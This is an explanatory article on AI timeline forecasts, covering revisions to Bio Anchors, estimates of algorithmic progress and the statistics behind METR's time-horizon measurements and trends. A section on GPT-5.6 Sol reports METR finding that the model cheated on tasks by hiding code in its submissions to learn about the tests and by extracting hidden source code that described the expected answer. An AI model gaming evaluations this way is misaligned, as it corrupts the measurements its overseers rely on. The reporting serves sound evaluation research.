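Her top-ranked reason was a change in what she was forecasting. In 2020 she had imagined a system that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems would soon automate the rest. If people alone would need ten years to build an AI scientist, AI systems that made the work ten times faster would cut that to one year. This lower bar also made shorter training horizons more plausible. She had expected a transformative model to need training in how to learn new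 skills efficiently, with a typical horizon of several hours. A system that writes machine-learning code might not need that, so she gave more weight to the possibility that scaling up language models to about the size of a brain would be enough.

Cotra also corrected her starting estimate of how many operations a dollar bought in 2020. It was too low by a factor of nearly ten, the product of three smaller errors of 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5. At the growth rates in her original model, this makes a difference of less than two years. Her other reasons for revising the forecast included faster progress than forecasters had expected on some benchmarks, and the likelihood that profitable AI products would attract more investment in research.

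One change pointed towards later dates. Cotra had assumed that the data needed to train a network with N parameters grows as N^0.8, but research published in 2022 suggested that it grows in proportion to N. A brain-sized network would therefore need more data and a more expensive training run. Readers objected that a discovery about how to train models more cheaply should make the forecast date earlier. They attributed the later date to fixing the network's size in advance.

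The ten-year shift combined a new definition, a corrected mistake, new data and changed judgement, and Cotra did not say how many years each contributed. Her reasons did not include a new measurement of algorithmic progress, though she did expect extra investment to speed up that progress. One reader had heard that recent data pointed to a halving time of about one year, and asked whether she still assumed 2.5 years.

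### Where the threefold and sixfold estimates come from

The usual source for the threefold-a-year figure is *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They collected more than 200 results for language models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text, then fitted an equation that predicts a model's error from its size, training data and release year. The effect of release year measures algorithmic progress. It implied that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or 2.8-fold progress a year. The 95 per cent interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, which gives a range of 7.5 to 11.6 years in the gap calculation.

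Other estimates are close to this one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of about fourfold a year, and a calculation of about threefold a year based on the falling prices of open models.

The sixfold figure is newer. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores from many tests into a single capability number C for each model, and related it to training compute F:

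C = k · log(F) + b

Here k is the capability a developer gains from more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To separate the two, they looked at families of models that one developer had trained by the same method at different sizes. Within such a family b stays constant, so the slope gives k. Only three families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's LLaMA, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of

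exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, a small change in it makes a large difference. The value of k from the original LLaMA family gives fivefold progress a year, while LLaMA 2 gives fourfold and LLaMA 3.1 gives twentyfold. If more compute improves capability only a little, as it appears to in the LLaMA 3.1 family, the equation assigns more of the observed improvement to algorithms. Ho and colleagues distrusted the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Including the statistical error in each estimate widens the range to between no progress and fiftyfold progress a year. When they looked at the models with the best algorithms for their time, instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to ninefold, with a range of threefold to fortyfold.

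A range of 1 to 50 gives anywhere from 16.6 years down to 4.3 in the gap calculation. The range also includes Cotra's 1.3-fold, which the 2024 interval rules out. The case that her figure was too low therefore rests much more on the agreement among several central estimates than on the sixfold figure alone. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the gain may come from better training data rather than new algorithms.

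*On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by the research group MIT FutureTech, raises a problem for the calculation itself. Most of the innovations the researchers tested gave small savings, less than tenfold combined. Most of the past decade's gains came from a few innovations that save more as training runs get larger. If that is right, g and a are not independent, and slower growth in physical compute would also slow algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues assume that the savings are the same at every scale and did not have enough data to check.

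### Catch-up progress

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 paper from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives much higher figures. It measures how fast the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls after some model has first reached it. The 60-fold figure in the title is the highest headline estimate. The median across capability levels is 16-fold a year, meaning that the compute needed halves about every three months. The author expected about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

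Nobody has reached transformative AI yet, so its date depends on how quickly the leaders improve their own methods. The 16-fold and 60-fold rates of catch-up progress are more relevant to how soon others could follow, and it would be a mistake to put them into the gap calculation, where they would give 5.5 or 4.2 years. If a company is the first to reach some level of capability and uses 10^26 operations, a competitor can match it a year later with about 6 × 10^24 at 16-fold progress. The competitor knows that the goal is achievable, can copy published methods and may be able to train on the leading model's answers, but none of this helps the first company reach the next level.

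The distinction between the two is not sharp. Hernandez and Brown also measured catch-up, and found that the compute later models needed to match AlexNet fell only 1.7-fold a year. Ho and colleagues also define progress by the compute needed to reach a fixed capability, though they estimate it from models at the frontier. MIRI's readers suspected that newer models do well partly because developers tune them to the tests or because test questions have leaked into the training data. Either would make catch-up look faster than it is.

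### Comparing the inputs with later data

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* draws on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who compared Epoch AI's data with the assumptions of Cotra and Tom Davidson, who built a successor to her model. They had expected effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic progress, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but Epoch AI's figures give 10.7-fold. Cotra and Davidson were nearly right about spending and hardware prices, despite the large rise in spending since 2020. They did not account for training runs getting longer, and they assumed algorithmic progress of 1.3-fold a year, where Epoch AI estimates threefold. On a logarithmic scale, underestimating algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the error in effective compute. When Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's model, it predicted artificial general intelligence in 2030.

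The comparison is less direct for algorithms than for the other inputs, because analysts can count chips and dollars, while the threefold figure comes from a statistical model and has a wide interval. Crox replaced an assumption with a better-supported estimate.

*Takeoff Speeds Update* also reruns Davidson's model with Epoch AI's figures, so its agreement with Crox is not independent confirmation. It raises the growth rate from 2.5-fold to about 12-fold a year, and the new inputs alone move full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. A separate change, which assumes that AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks, has a larger effect. It lowers the compute needed for full automation from 10^36 to about 2 × 10^32 operations, which alone moves the date to 2032. The two changes together move it to late 2028. The 2.5 per cent figure is a judgement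 that the update describes as hard to ground in data.

This result is in tension with the retrospective's claim that the choice of anchor hardly mattered. Keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, would barely have changed Cotra's forecast, because the high and low anchors roughly cancelled out. An error in the compute requirement matters more when effective compute is growing slowly. At 10.7-fold growth a year, a thousandfold error shifts the forecast by less than three years, but if spending has levelled off and only algorithms are improving, at 1.3-fold a year, the same error shifts it by 25 years.

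Some critics questioned the assumed rate of algorithmic progress early on. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that a model with many parts could depend on one or two numbers, and remarked in passing that little research supported the algorithmic one. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, predicted that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, and objected that she had entered the rate as a single value instead of a distribution. As a result, her wide range of dates reflected uncertainty about the compute requirement but very little uncertainty about growth. The model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as the median that the retrospective gives as current in 2026.

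Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, rejected the whole approach. He expected a new kind of AI to make the calculation irrelevant, and argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something better before then. According to the retrospective, no such new kind of AI had appeared by early 2026, though his preference for earlier dates seems to have held up better than his reason for it.

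### Was the model only meant to set bounds?

Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, had already conceded most of the model's faults in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021). Cotra's calculation treats compute as the only obstacle and assumes one enormous training run, and he thought both assumptions were unrealistic. Bio Anchors also leaves out influences that are almost certain to matter, whereas a climate model tries to include every major influence on temperature. He argued that the model was useful for showing which probabilities a reasonable person could defend.

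| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's own probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33% to 90% |

These bounds are hard to refute because they apply to probabilities rather than dates. If transformative AI arrived in 2030, that would not prove wrong someone who had given it a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2036. Researchers can, however, check whether the bounds still hold with better inputs.

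Karnofsky's lower bounds hold up under faster algorithmic progress. His main argument for them was that by 2060 developers would be able to afford even absurdly large training runs, and faster progress only brings that date closer. The 50 per cent ceiling for 2036 is harder to defend. One of his reasons for it was that if long horizons turned out to be necessary, there would hardly be enough compute by then. Over 15 years, growth of 3.6-fold a year adds about eight orders of magnitude of effective compute, well short of the thirteen needed for a one-year horizon in the example above. Growth of 10.7-fold a year would add fifteen. That rate might not last 15 years, since *Takeoff Speeds Update* projects that money will limit physical compute from about 2030, but even its conservative scenario has full automation in 2035.

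Karnofsky's other reasons for the ceiling do not depend on compute. Developers might still lack suitable training data and environments for the hardest tasks after 15 years, and estimates of algorithmic progress do not cover this. Most of the 2030 dates also refer to a different milestone, AI that can do people's work. Cotra's original threshold was an economy growing by 20 or 30 per cent a year, and a median in the 2040s for that is still defensible.

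## METR's time horizon for one AI model: how the estimate depends on the analysis

Forecasters who rely on compute have to guess how much computation a capability will take. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures capability more directly by giving AI models tasks that people have also been timed on. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which METR's fitted curve gives the model an even chance of success. These horizons have been doubling every few months, and forecasters extend the trend, but each point on it is an estimate from a statistical model. METR first published an estimate of about 14.5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its later analyses of Opus 4.6 produced estimates ranging from about five hours to 12.

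### How 228 tasks become one number

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time-horizon method. METR's current task set, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six take a person seconds; one example is picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 157 take from about a minute to 30 hours, and the remaining five are machine-learning research problems rated at eight hours each.

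To find out how long a task takes, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt it, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. METR's Thomas Kwa, the original paper's first author, has noted that an ordinary average would make the times about 25 per cent longer, and that counting failed attempts as evidence of a longer task would also lengthen them. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR has no usable human times for 29 per cent of the tasks and relies on an expert's figure instead. The people METR times are also new to the project, so a "two-hour task" is one that takes a capable newcomer two hours. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

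Each AI model then attempts each task several times, about eight in the original paper and six under the current procedure. Each attempt either passes or fails. If a task has a graded score, METR sets a pass mark based on human performance. For the eight-hour research problems, the pass mark was the average score people reached in seven to nine hours.

METR next fits a curve to the passes and failures. If t is the human time for a task, the model's probability of success is

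p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The fit has two parameters for each AI model. The level h is the 50 per cent horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. To find the 80 per cent horizon, set p to 0.8, which makes (t/h)^β equal to 1/4, and solve for t:

80 per cent horizon = h · (1/4)^(1/β)

With β = 1, the 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon. For Opus 4.6, the 50 per cent horizon is about 12 hours and the 80 per cent horizon about 70 minutes, a ratio of roughly ten, so β must be about 0.6. Both horizons are calculated from the same two numbers, so the 80 per cent figure is not a separate measurement. Kwa points out that better performance on very hard tasks can lower the 80 per cent figure, because changing one end of the curve also changes the other.

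METR groups similar tasks into about 80 families. It weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

METR calculates the published interval with a bootstrap. It draws a random sample of task families, with repeats allowed, then tasks within each family and attempts within each task, and fits the curve again. Kwa and colleagues did this 10,000 times and took the middle 95 per cent of the results as the interval. For Claude Opus 4.5 on the original set of tasks, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes and the interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

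### What a 50 per cent chance means

A 50 per cent horizon of two hours means that a model succeeds in half its attempts at two-hour tasks overall, but its success rate varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at the time, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI models. In 83 per cent of cases, a model's attempts at a task all had the same outcome, compared with about 60 per cent expected if the attempts were independent. Repeating a task therefore adds much less information than attempting a new one.

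The slope also can't establish how an AI model's minute-by-minute risk of failure changes during a task, although several analysts have treated the curve as a survival curve and concluded that the risk declines. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that whenever β is 1 or less, the same curve could arise if the risk were constant within every task and some tasks were harder than others of the same length. Repeated attempts can help to separate these explanations. For the five leading models in the older data, these attempts are evidence against a declining risk, given several assumptions that Zhao could not test. In the newer data, the answer depends on how METR obtained the human times.

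### The mistake corrected in March 2026

Until 3 March 2026, METR's curve-fitting procedure included a penalty proportional to β², as METR (2026) explained in a note published on 20 March. Statisticians call this regularisation and use it to prevent extreme estimates. Here it made every curve a little flatter than the one that best fitted the data, and METR conceded that there was no good reason to pull slopes towards zero.

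A flatter curve raises the horizons of strong models and lowers those of weak ones. To see why, suppose the data establish a model's success rate p at one task length t, and only the slope is in doubt. Rearranging the formula gives

h = t · (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

The table uses invented success rates.

| Model | Success rate established by the data | h if β = 1 | h if β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 70 per cent on 4-hour tasks | 9.3 hours | 16.4 hours |
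| Weak | 30 per cent on 4-minute tasks | 1.7 minutes | 1.0 minute |

Most of the tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so most of the data come from tasks it usually completes. The fitted curve has to fall from there to 50 per cent, and a flatter curve reaches that point at a longer task length, so a curve that is too flat overestimates the horizon. Most of the tasks are longer than a weak model's horizon, so a curve that is too flat underestimates it.

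The correction lowered recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent and generally raised their 80 per cent horizons. The website Aigazine had reported METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6 as about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to nearly 98 hours. The corrected estimate is 11 hours 59 minutes, about 17 per cent lower, although the model's abilities had not changed.

### Why easy tasks affect the estimate for hard ones

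In the same note, METR tested how much other reasonable analysis choices would change the estimate. It focused on Opus 4.6, which then had the longest time horizon, because few tasks were hard enough to show where the model stops succeeding.

In one test, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved on the model's real performance, its 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80 per cent horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

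This happens because the fitting procedure penalises each failure by the negative logarithm of the probability the curve gave it, so unlikely failures count heavily. With a 12-hour horizon and β = 1, the curve gives a 0.14 per cent chance of failing a one-minute task. A failure there adds a penalty of about 6.6, compared with 0.7 for a failure on a 12-hour task. Flattening the curve to β = 0.6 raises the chance of failing the one-minute task to 1.9 per cent and lowers the penalty to about 4.0. A few failures on very short tasks can therefore flatten the whole curve and, for a strong model, increase the estimated 50 per cent horizon. Longer tasks would normally prevent this, but METR has none over 30 hours.

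METR tried about ten other curves and fitting methods. Some allowed for a small failure rate on even the easiest tasks, others gave less weight to individual unexpected results, and a few fitted the data without assuming a particular shape. Across the reasonable methods, the 50 per cent horizon of Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80 per cent horizon by a factor of 2, while the estimates for other models varied less.

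METR compared the methods by leaving out one family of tasks at a time, fitting each curve to the other families, and checking its predictions for the missing one. A logistic curve with a single slope shared by all AI models did best on both measures of error. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, repeated the comparison and found that the shared slope beat METR's separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures. With the shared slope, the estimated time horizon for Opus 4.6 is roughly 8 hours 20 minutes.

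The shared slope also mostly removes the perverse result. With the slope fixed, h depends only on the weighted total of a model's passes, so passing another task can only raise it. The drawback is that it no longer matters which tasks the model passed. A test that covers all 228 tasks can show little about the longest ones, because there are so few of them.

Nguyen and Fithian's own models, which let task difficulty rise unevenly with the time humans take, predicted better still. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models, so a rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 represents much less progress than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Allowing for this unevenness changes the estimates most for AI models of the GPT-4 era. For the strongest AI models, their curves nearly match the simple shared-slope curve.

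### Uncertain task lengths

The curve treats the human times as exact, but they have large errors. METR estimates that 80 per cent of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80 per cent of expert estimates within a factor of four. Averaging several attempts reduces the error, but many tasks have only an expert estimate.

Errors in estimated task length don't cancel out among the tasks listed as longest, since a disproportionate number of them will be there because someone overestimated them. If a four-hour task is listed as taking twelve hours, a model that passes it is counted as having passed a twelve-hour task.

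METR first tried capping task lengths at eight hours. This lowered recent models' 50 per cent horizons by 10 to 15 per cent, but some stayed above eight hours. METR took this as a sign that gross overestimates of long tasks were not responsible for the high figures. However, the curve for those models crosses 50 per cent beyond the longest task in the capped data, where there are no tasks to check it against.

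The second remedy was a technique called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". METR added random errors to the task lengths, created 200 altered datasets at each level of added noise, and recorded how the fitted horizon changed. It then assumed that

horizon with added noise / measured horizon = exp(b · λ)

Here λ is the amount of added noise as a multiple of the noise already in the data, and b is estimated from the simulations. Setting λ to −1 gives the horizon that noise-free data would have produced. For Opus 4.6 with the standard curve, that horizon is 7 hours 38 minutes, 36 per cent lower than the uncorrected estimate.

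This correction is also an extrapolation, from more noise to less, and METR put little weight on the exact figure. Doubling the noise sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it, and METR could not rule out any true reduction between zero and 60 per cent. Still, the correction brought the estimates from four types of curve closer together, from a range of about 8 to 12 hours to between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. The shared-slope estimate moved by only 6 per cent, which is another reason to favour it.

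The table lists the main results for Opus 4.6. METR reported some of them as percentage changes, so several of the figures marked "about" were calculated from those percentages.

| Analysis | 50 per cent horizon | 80 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Standard curve, after the March correction | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes passed | about 9 h | over 2 h |
| One slope for all AI models | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
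| Standard curve, adjusted for noise | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| One slope, adjusted for noise | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 30 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

### The shortage of long tasks

The largest single drop in the table comes from leaving out the public tasks. About 15 per cent of the tasks are public, so a developer may have trained a model on them. Excluding them changes the 50 per cent horizon by only 5 to 10 per cent for most models, but by 40 per cent for Opus 4.6.

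Almost all of this comes from the five eight-hour research problems, which are all public. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0 to 50 per cent of its attempts and Opus 4.6 in 86 to 100 per cent. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. METR thinks the scores are probably legitimate, because Opus 4.6 is good at this sort of optimisation problem in general. If so, 12 hours is the better of the two estimates, but nearly five of those hours come from a handful of tasks of one type.

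Outside critics had been making a similar complaint since 2025. One critic whom Nguyen and Fithian cite counted just 14 tasks between one and four hours long in the original set, although the leading models' horizons were in that range for most of 2025. The same critic noted that the subjects of the tasks were public, so a developer could train a model on similar problems, even unintentionally, and the model's horizon could become much longer if it passed just one or two more tasks. METR's private-task check can detect training on the public tasks themselves, but not training on similar ones.

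In January, METR (2026) announced Time Horizon 1.1, which added tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper limit of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks, one fewer than before, and estimated the rest.

The new version also showed how much the choice of tasks affects the estimates. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Random variation and new testing software contributed to these changes, though METR attributes only a small part to the software. It thinks the difficulty of the new tasks is probably distributed slightly differently, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. By February, METR (2026) was describing even the larger set of tasks as nearly saturated.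 Since May, its results page has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

METR replies to worries about the analysis that most reasonable variants stay inside the published intervals, and that the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve. The evidence largely supports this. The intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction, which is more than any change of curve moved the estimate. Even the combined adjustments in the last row of the table give an estimate only slightly below the original six-hour lower limit for Opus 4.6, and the March correction would presumably have lowered that limit too.

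The reply offers less support for the central estimate. METR's interval, like others computed by resampling, does not account for measurement errors or the choice of a wrong curve. These add to the uncertainty even when the effect of each is small enough to fall within the interval. Most of the variants also give a 50 per cent horizon below the published number. On this evidence, seven or eight hours is at least as defensible for Opus 4.6 as twelve.

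### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

All these analyses assume that METR knows which attempts succeeded, but that was in question for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In a June post, METR (2026) reported that it had detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the task. In one case Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests it would have to pass, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

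| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a far wider spread than METR found among curves for Opus 4.6. Each of the three rules has a drawback. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the upper limit is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. The amount of cheating, and therefore the horizon, may also depend on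 how the instructions are worded.

METR called none of the three numbers a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, it judged that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. That judgment favours the lowest figure, 11.3 hours. But a forecaster who picks that figure because it agrees with the trend can't use it as new evidence that the trend has continued.

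## METR's time-horizon trend: how the forecast depends on the period and the curve

Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the growth rate of time horizons than in any one AI model's horizon, because an error that scales every model's horizon by a similar factor leaves the growth rate unchanged. But the growth rate depends on which years the trend line covers, and a forecast also assumes the line will stay straight.

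### The seven-month trend of March 2025

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the first version of the paper that introduced the method, fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon:

log(horizon) = a + b · release date

METR's trend line covered 11 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. It gave a doubling time of 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95 per cent interval of 171 to 249 days.

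METR's first, exploratory trend started with GPT-4, because models from before 2023 failed all the longer tasks, which take people at least a minute. In that trend, the time horizon doubled about every six months, or every three months with only models from 2024. METR decided that no extrapolation from such a short series would be robust, so it wrote the 66 very short tasks to extend the series back to 2019. It later fitted a line to the longer tasks and the models from 2023 onwards. That line gave a doubling time of 191 days and, extended backwards, roughly matched the older models. This is a better test of the line than a close match to the data used to fit it, because the older models had no influence on it.

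Kwa and colleagues forecast when AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. New employees often become productive after about a month, so an AI system with this horizon might be able to learn the background to a job as a person does. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, had a horizon of 39 minutes, which is eight doublings short of the target. At 218 days per doubling, one of the paper's estimates of the past rate, reaching the target would take 4.8 years from o1's release. Halving o1's horizon would add 0.6 years to that estimate, while doubling the doubling time would add 4.8 years.

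The full forecast had an 80 per cent interval from late 2028 to early 2031, centred on late 2029. METR calculated it by randomly altering the data 10,000 times for each source of noise, such as the choice of tasks and models and the human times. The calculation left out future changes in the growth rate and differences between test tasks and real work, which METR said caused most of its uncertainty. When METR used only the six models from 2024 and 2025, half the probability fell in 2027 and early 2028, roughly two years earlier than in the full forecast.

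### Faster growth in the January 2026 edition

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeated the analysis with the larger set of tasks. The table shows doubling times in days, with 95 per cent intervals where METR gave them.

| Models released | Old tasks | New tasks | Growth per year at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 (162 to 223) | 196.5 | 3.6x |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 (129 to 211) | 130.8 (107 to 161) | 6.9x |
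| Since 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 | 17x |

METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because a description was confusing, a task was easy to cheat on or the scoring had errors. It then re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the original 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, and the oldest needed different software. The new figure for the whole period since 2019 therefore reuses the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so its close match with the earlier figure is only weak evidence that the earlier one was right.

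The trend since 2023 became steeper because the new tasks lowered the horizons at its start and raised those at its end. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 came out 640 days before GPT-5. On the old tasks, the horizon rose from 8.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 138 minutes for GPT-5, which is four doublings of 159 days each. On the new tasks, it rose from 3.6 to 214 minutes, or 5.9 doublings of 109 days each.

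METR points out that the new estimate of the doubling time since 2023 lies within the old interval. But that interval shows how much the estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two editions share 155 tasks. If the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty, as METR suspects, the two editions also measure slightly different quantities.

Another possible explanation for the faster growth is that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models, as Nguyen and Fithian found. The leading models passed through that range in 2023 and 2024, which would have made their horizons grow unusually fast. But growth stayed fast afterward. The horizon doubled about every 101 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours a year later. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was 8 hours, the doubling time was still only 120 days.

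### From 12 hours to a working month

To get from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to a working month of 167 hours, the time horizon must double log2(167/12), or 3.8, times. The table shows how long that would take at each of METR's January rates. The last column shows the effect of lowering the starting horizon by 40 per cent, which is how much Opus 4.6's horizon fell when METR left out the public tasks.

| Doubling time | Wait from 12 hours | Date, counting from February 2026 | Extra wait if the start is 40% lower |
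|---|---|---|---|
| 88.6 days | 337 days | January 2027 | 65 days |
| 130.8 days | 497 days | mid-2027 | 96 days |
| 196.5 days | 747 days | early 2028 | 145 days |

Changing the period moves the date by 410 days, far more than this large cut in the starting level does. A forecaster who believes that AI progress changed pace in 2024 will choose the top row, while one who thinks the recent speed-up is temporary will choose the bottom row.

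*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how errors in the human times affect the level and slope of the trend. It allowed for failed attempts, small samples and tasks that nobody had completed, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which at the fastest rate shifts the forecast by about 106 days.

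ErnestScribbler couldn't test for one bias that would affect the slope. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, especially for the longest ones. METR's figures would then understate how fast horizons have grown.

The January rates also predate the March 2026 correction, while the 12-hour starting point comes after it. The correction lowered the horizons of strong models and raised those of weak ones, so it should have lengthened the doubling times, but a rough calculation suggests the effect is small. On the new tasks, the horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o, from May 2024, to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, from late 2025, which is six doublings. Lowering Opus 4.5's horizon by 20 per cent, the largest correction METR reported, removes about a third of a doubling. The doubling time then rises from 88.6 to about 94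 days, and the forecast date for a horizon of one working month becomes nearly three weeks later.

### Exponential growth or an S-curve

All these dates assume that the growth is exponential. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to 15 leading models in METR's older data. It has the form

h = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

where K is the ceiling and r the early growth rate. At the inflection point, t0, the curve stops getting steeper and begins to level off. Kwa and colleagues had reported that any inflection was far in the future, but this fit put it on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

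The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Much of that difference comes from how Ge and colleagues measured the error. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, so a twofold error counts the same for an old model as for a new one. Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon itself, which gives the latest models most of the influence. A 20 per cent error on the 173-minute horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the newest model in their data, counts about 40 times as much as a twofold error on the 5.4-minute horizon of the first GPT-4.

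Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they compared the curves on the same data they had used to fit them, and that using different fitting methods made the comparison unfair. They wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast is, and they also consider continued exponential growth plausible.

Later measurements count against this S-curve. A curve of this form reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The leading models of mid-2025 had horizons of around 100 minutes on the old tasks, so the fitted curve must level off between three and four hours. METR's December 2025 estimate for Opus 4.5 was already higher, at 4 hours 49 minutes, though its wide interval began below two hours. Even METR's lowest estimate for Opus 4.6, 5 hours 20 minutes, is above that ceiling.

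Ge and colleagues' second model, which is harder to dismiss than their first, multiplies two S-curves. One represents the abilities of the underlying language model, and the other represents reasoning, the step-by-step problem solving that developers began to train into models in 2024. The first curve has its inflection point in November 2024 and the second in June 2026. A series of such curves can look exponential for years if each new technology takes off as the previous one levels off. The combined forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattens. However, it has to flatten because the model includes only two technologies. Whether the actual trend flattens depends on whether a third arrives, which Ge and colleagues say can't be determined from the horizon data.

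A Bayesian re-analysis of the Time Horizon 1.1 data, with models up to December 2025, compared four paths for AI ability: one equivalent to exponential growth in the horizon, two that accelerate and one that levels off. The average squared error of the predicted probabilities was 0.067 for all four, and their scores for predicting left-out data differed by at most about six points. Adding the models from 2019 onwards reduced that difference to about three points. Although the curves nearly agreed about the past, forecasts from the one that levels off almost never reached a horizon of one working month.

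But this test had little power to find a difference. The analysis allowed each AI model to be better or worse than the curve predicted for its release date, so a badly shaped curve could still fit the individual models. The test also predicted left-out results from within the period the data covers, which is easier than predicting the performance of models that don't exist yet.

### The case for the exponential

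Kwa and colleagues tried a linear trend and a hyperbolic one, which rises to infinity at a fixed date, and both fit the 2019 to 2025 data much worse than the exponential. The exponential explained at least 96 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon with only two parameters. They thought that, with 11 data points, a more flexible curve would be more likely to fit noise than to forecast well. METR has also found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, although the horizons differ greatly.

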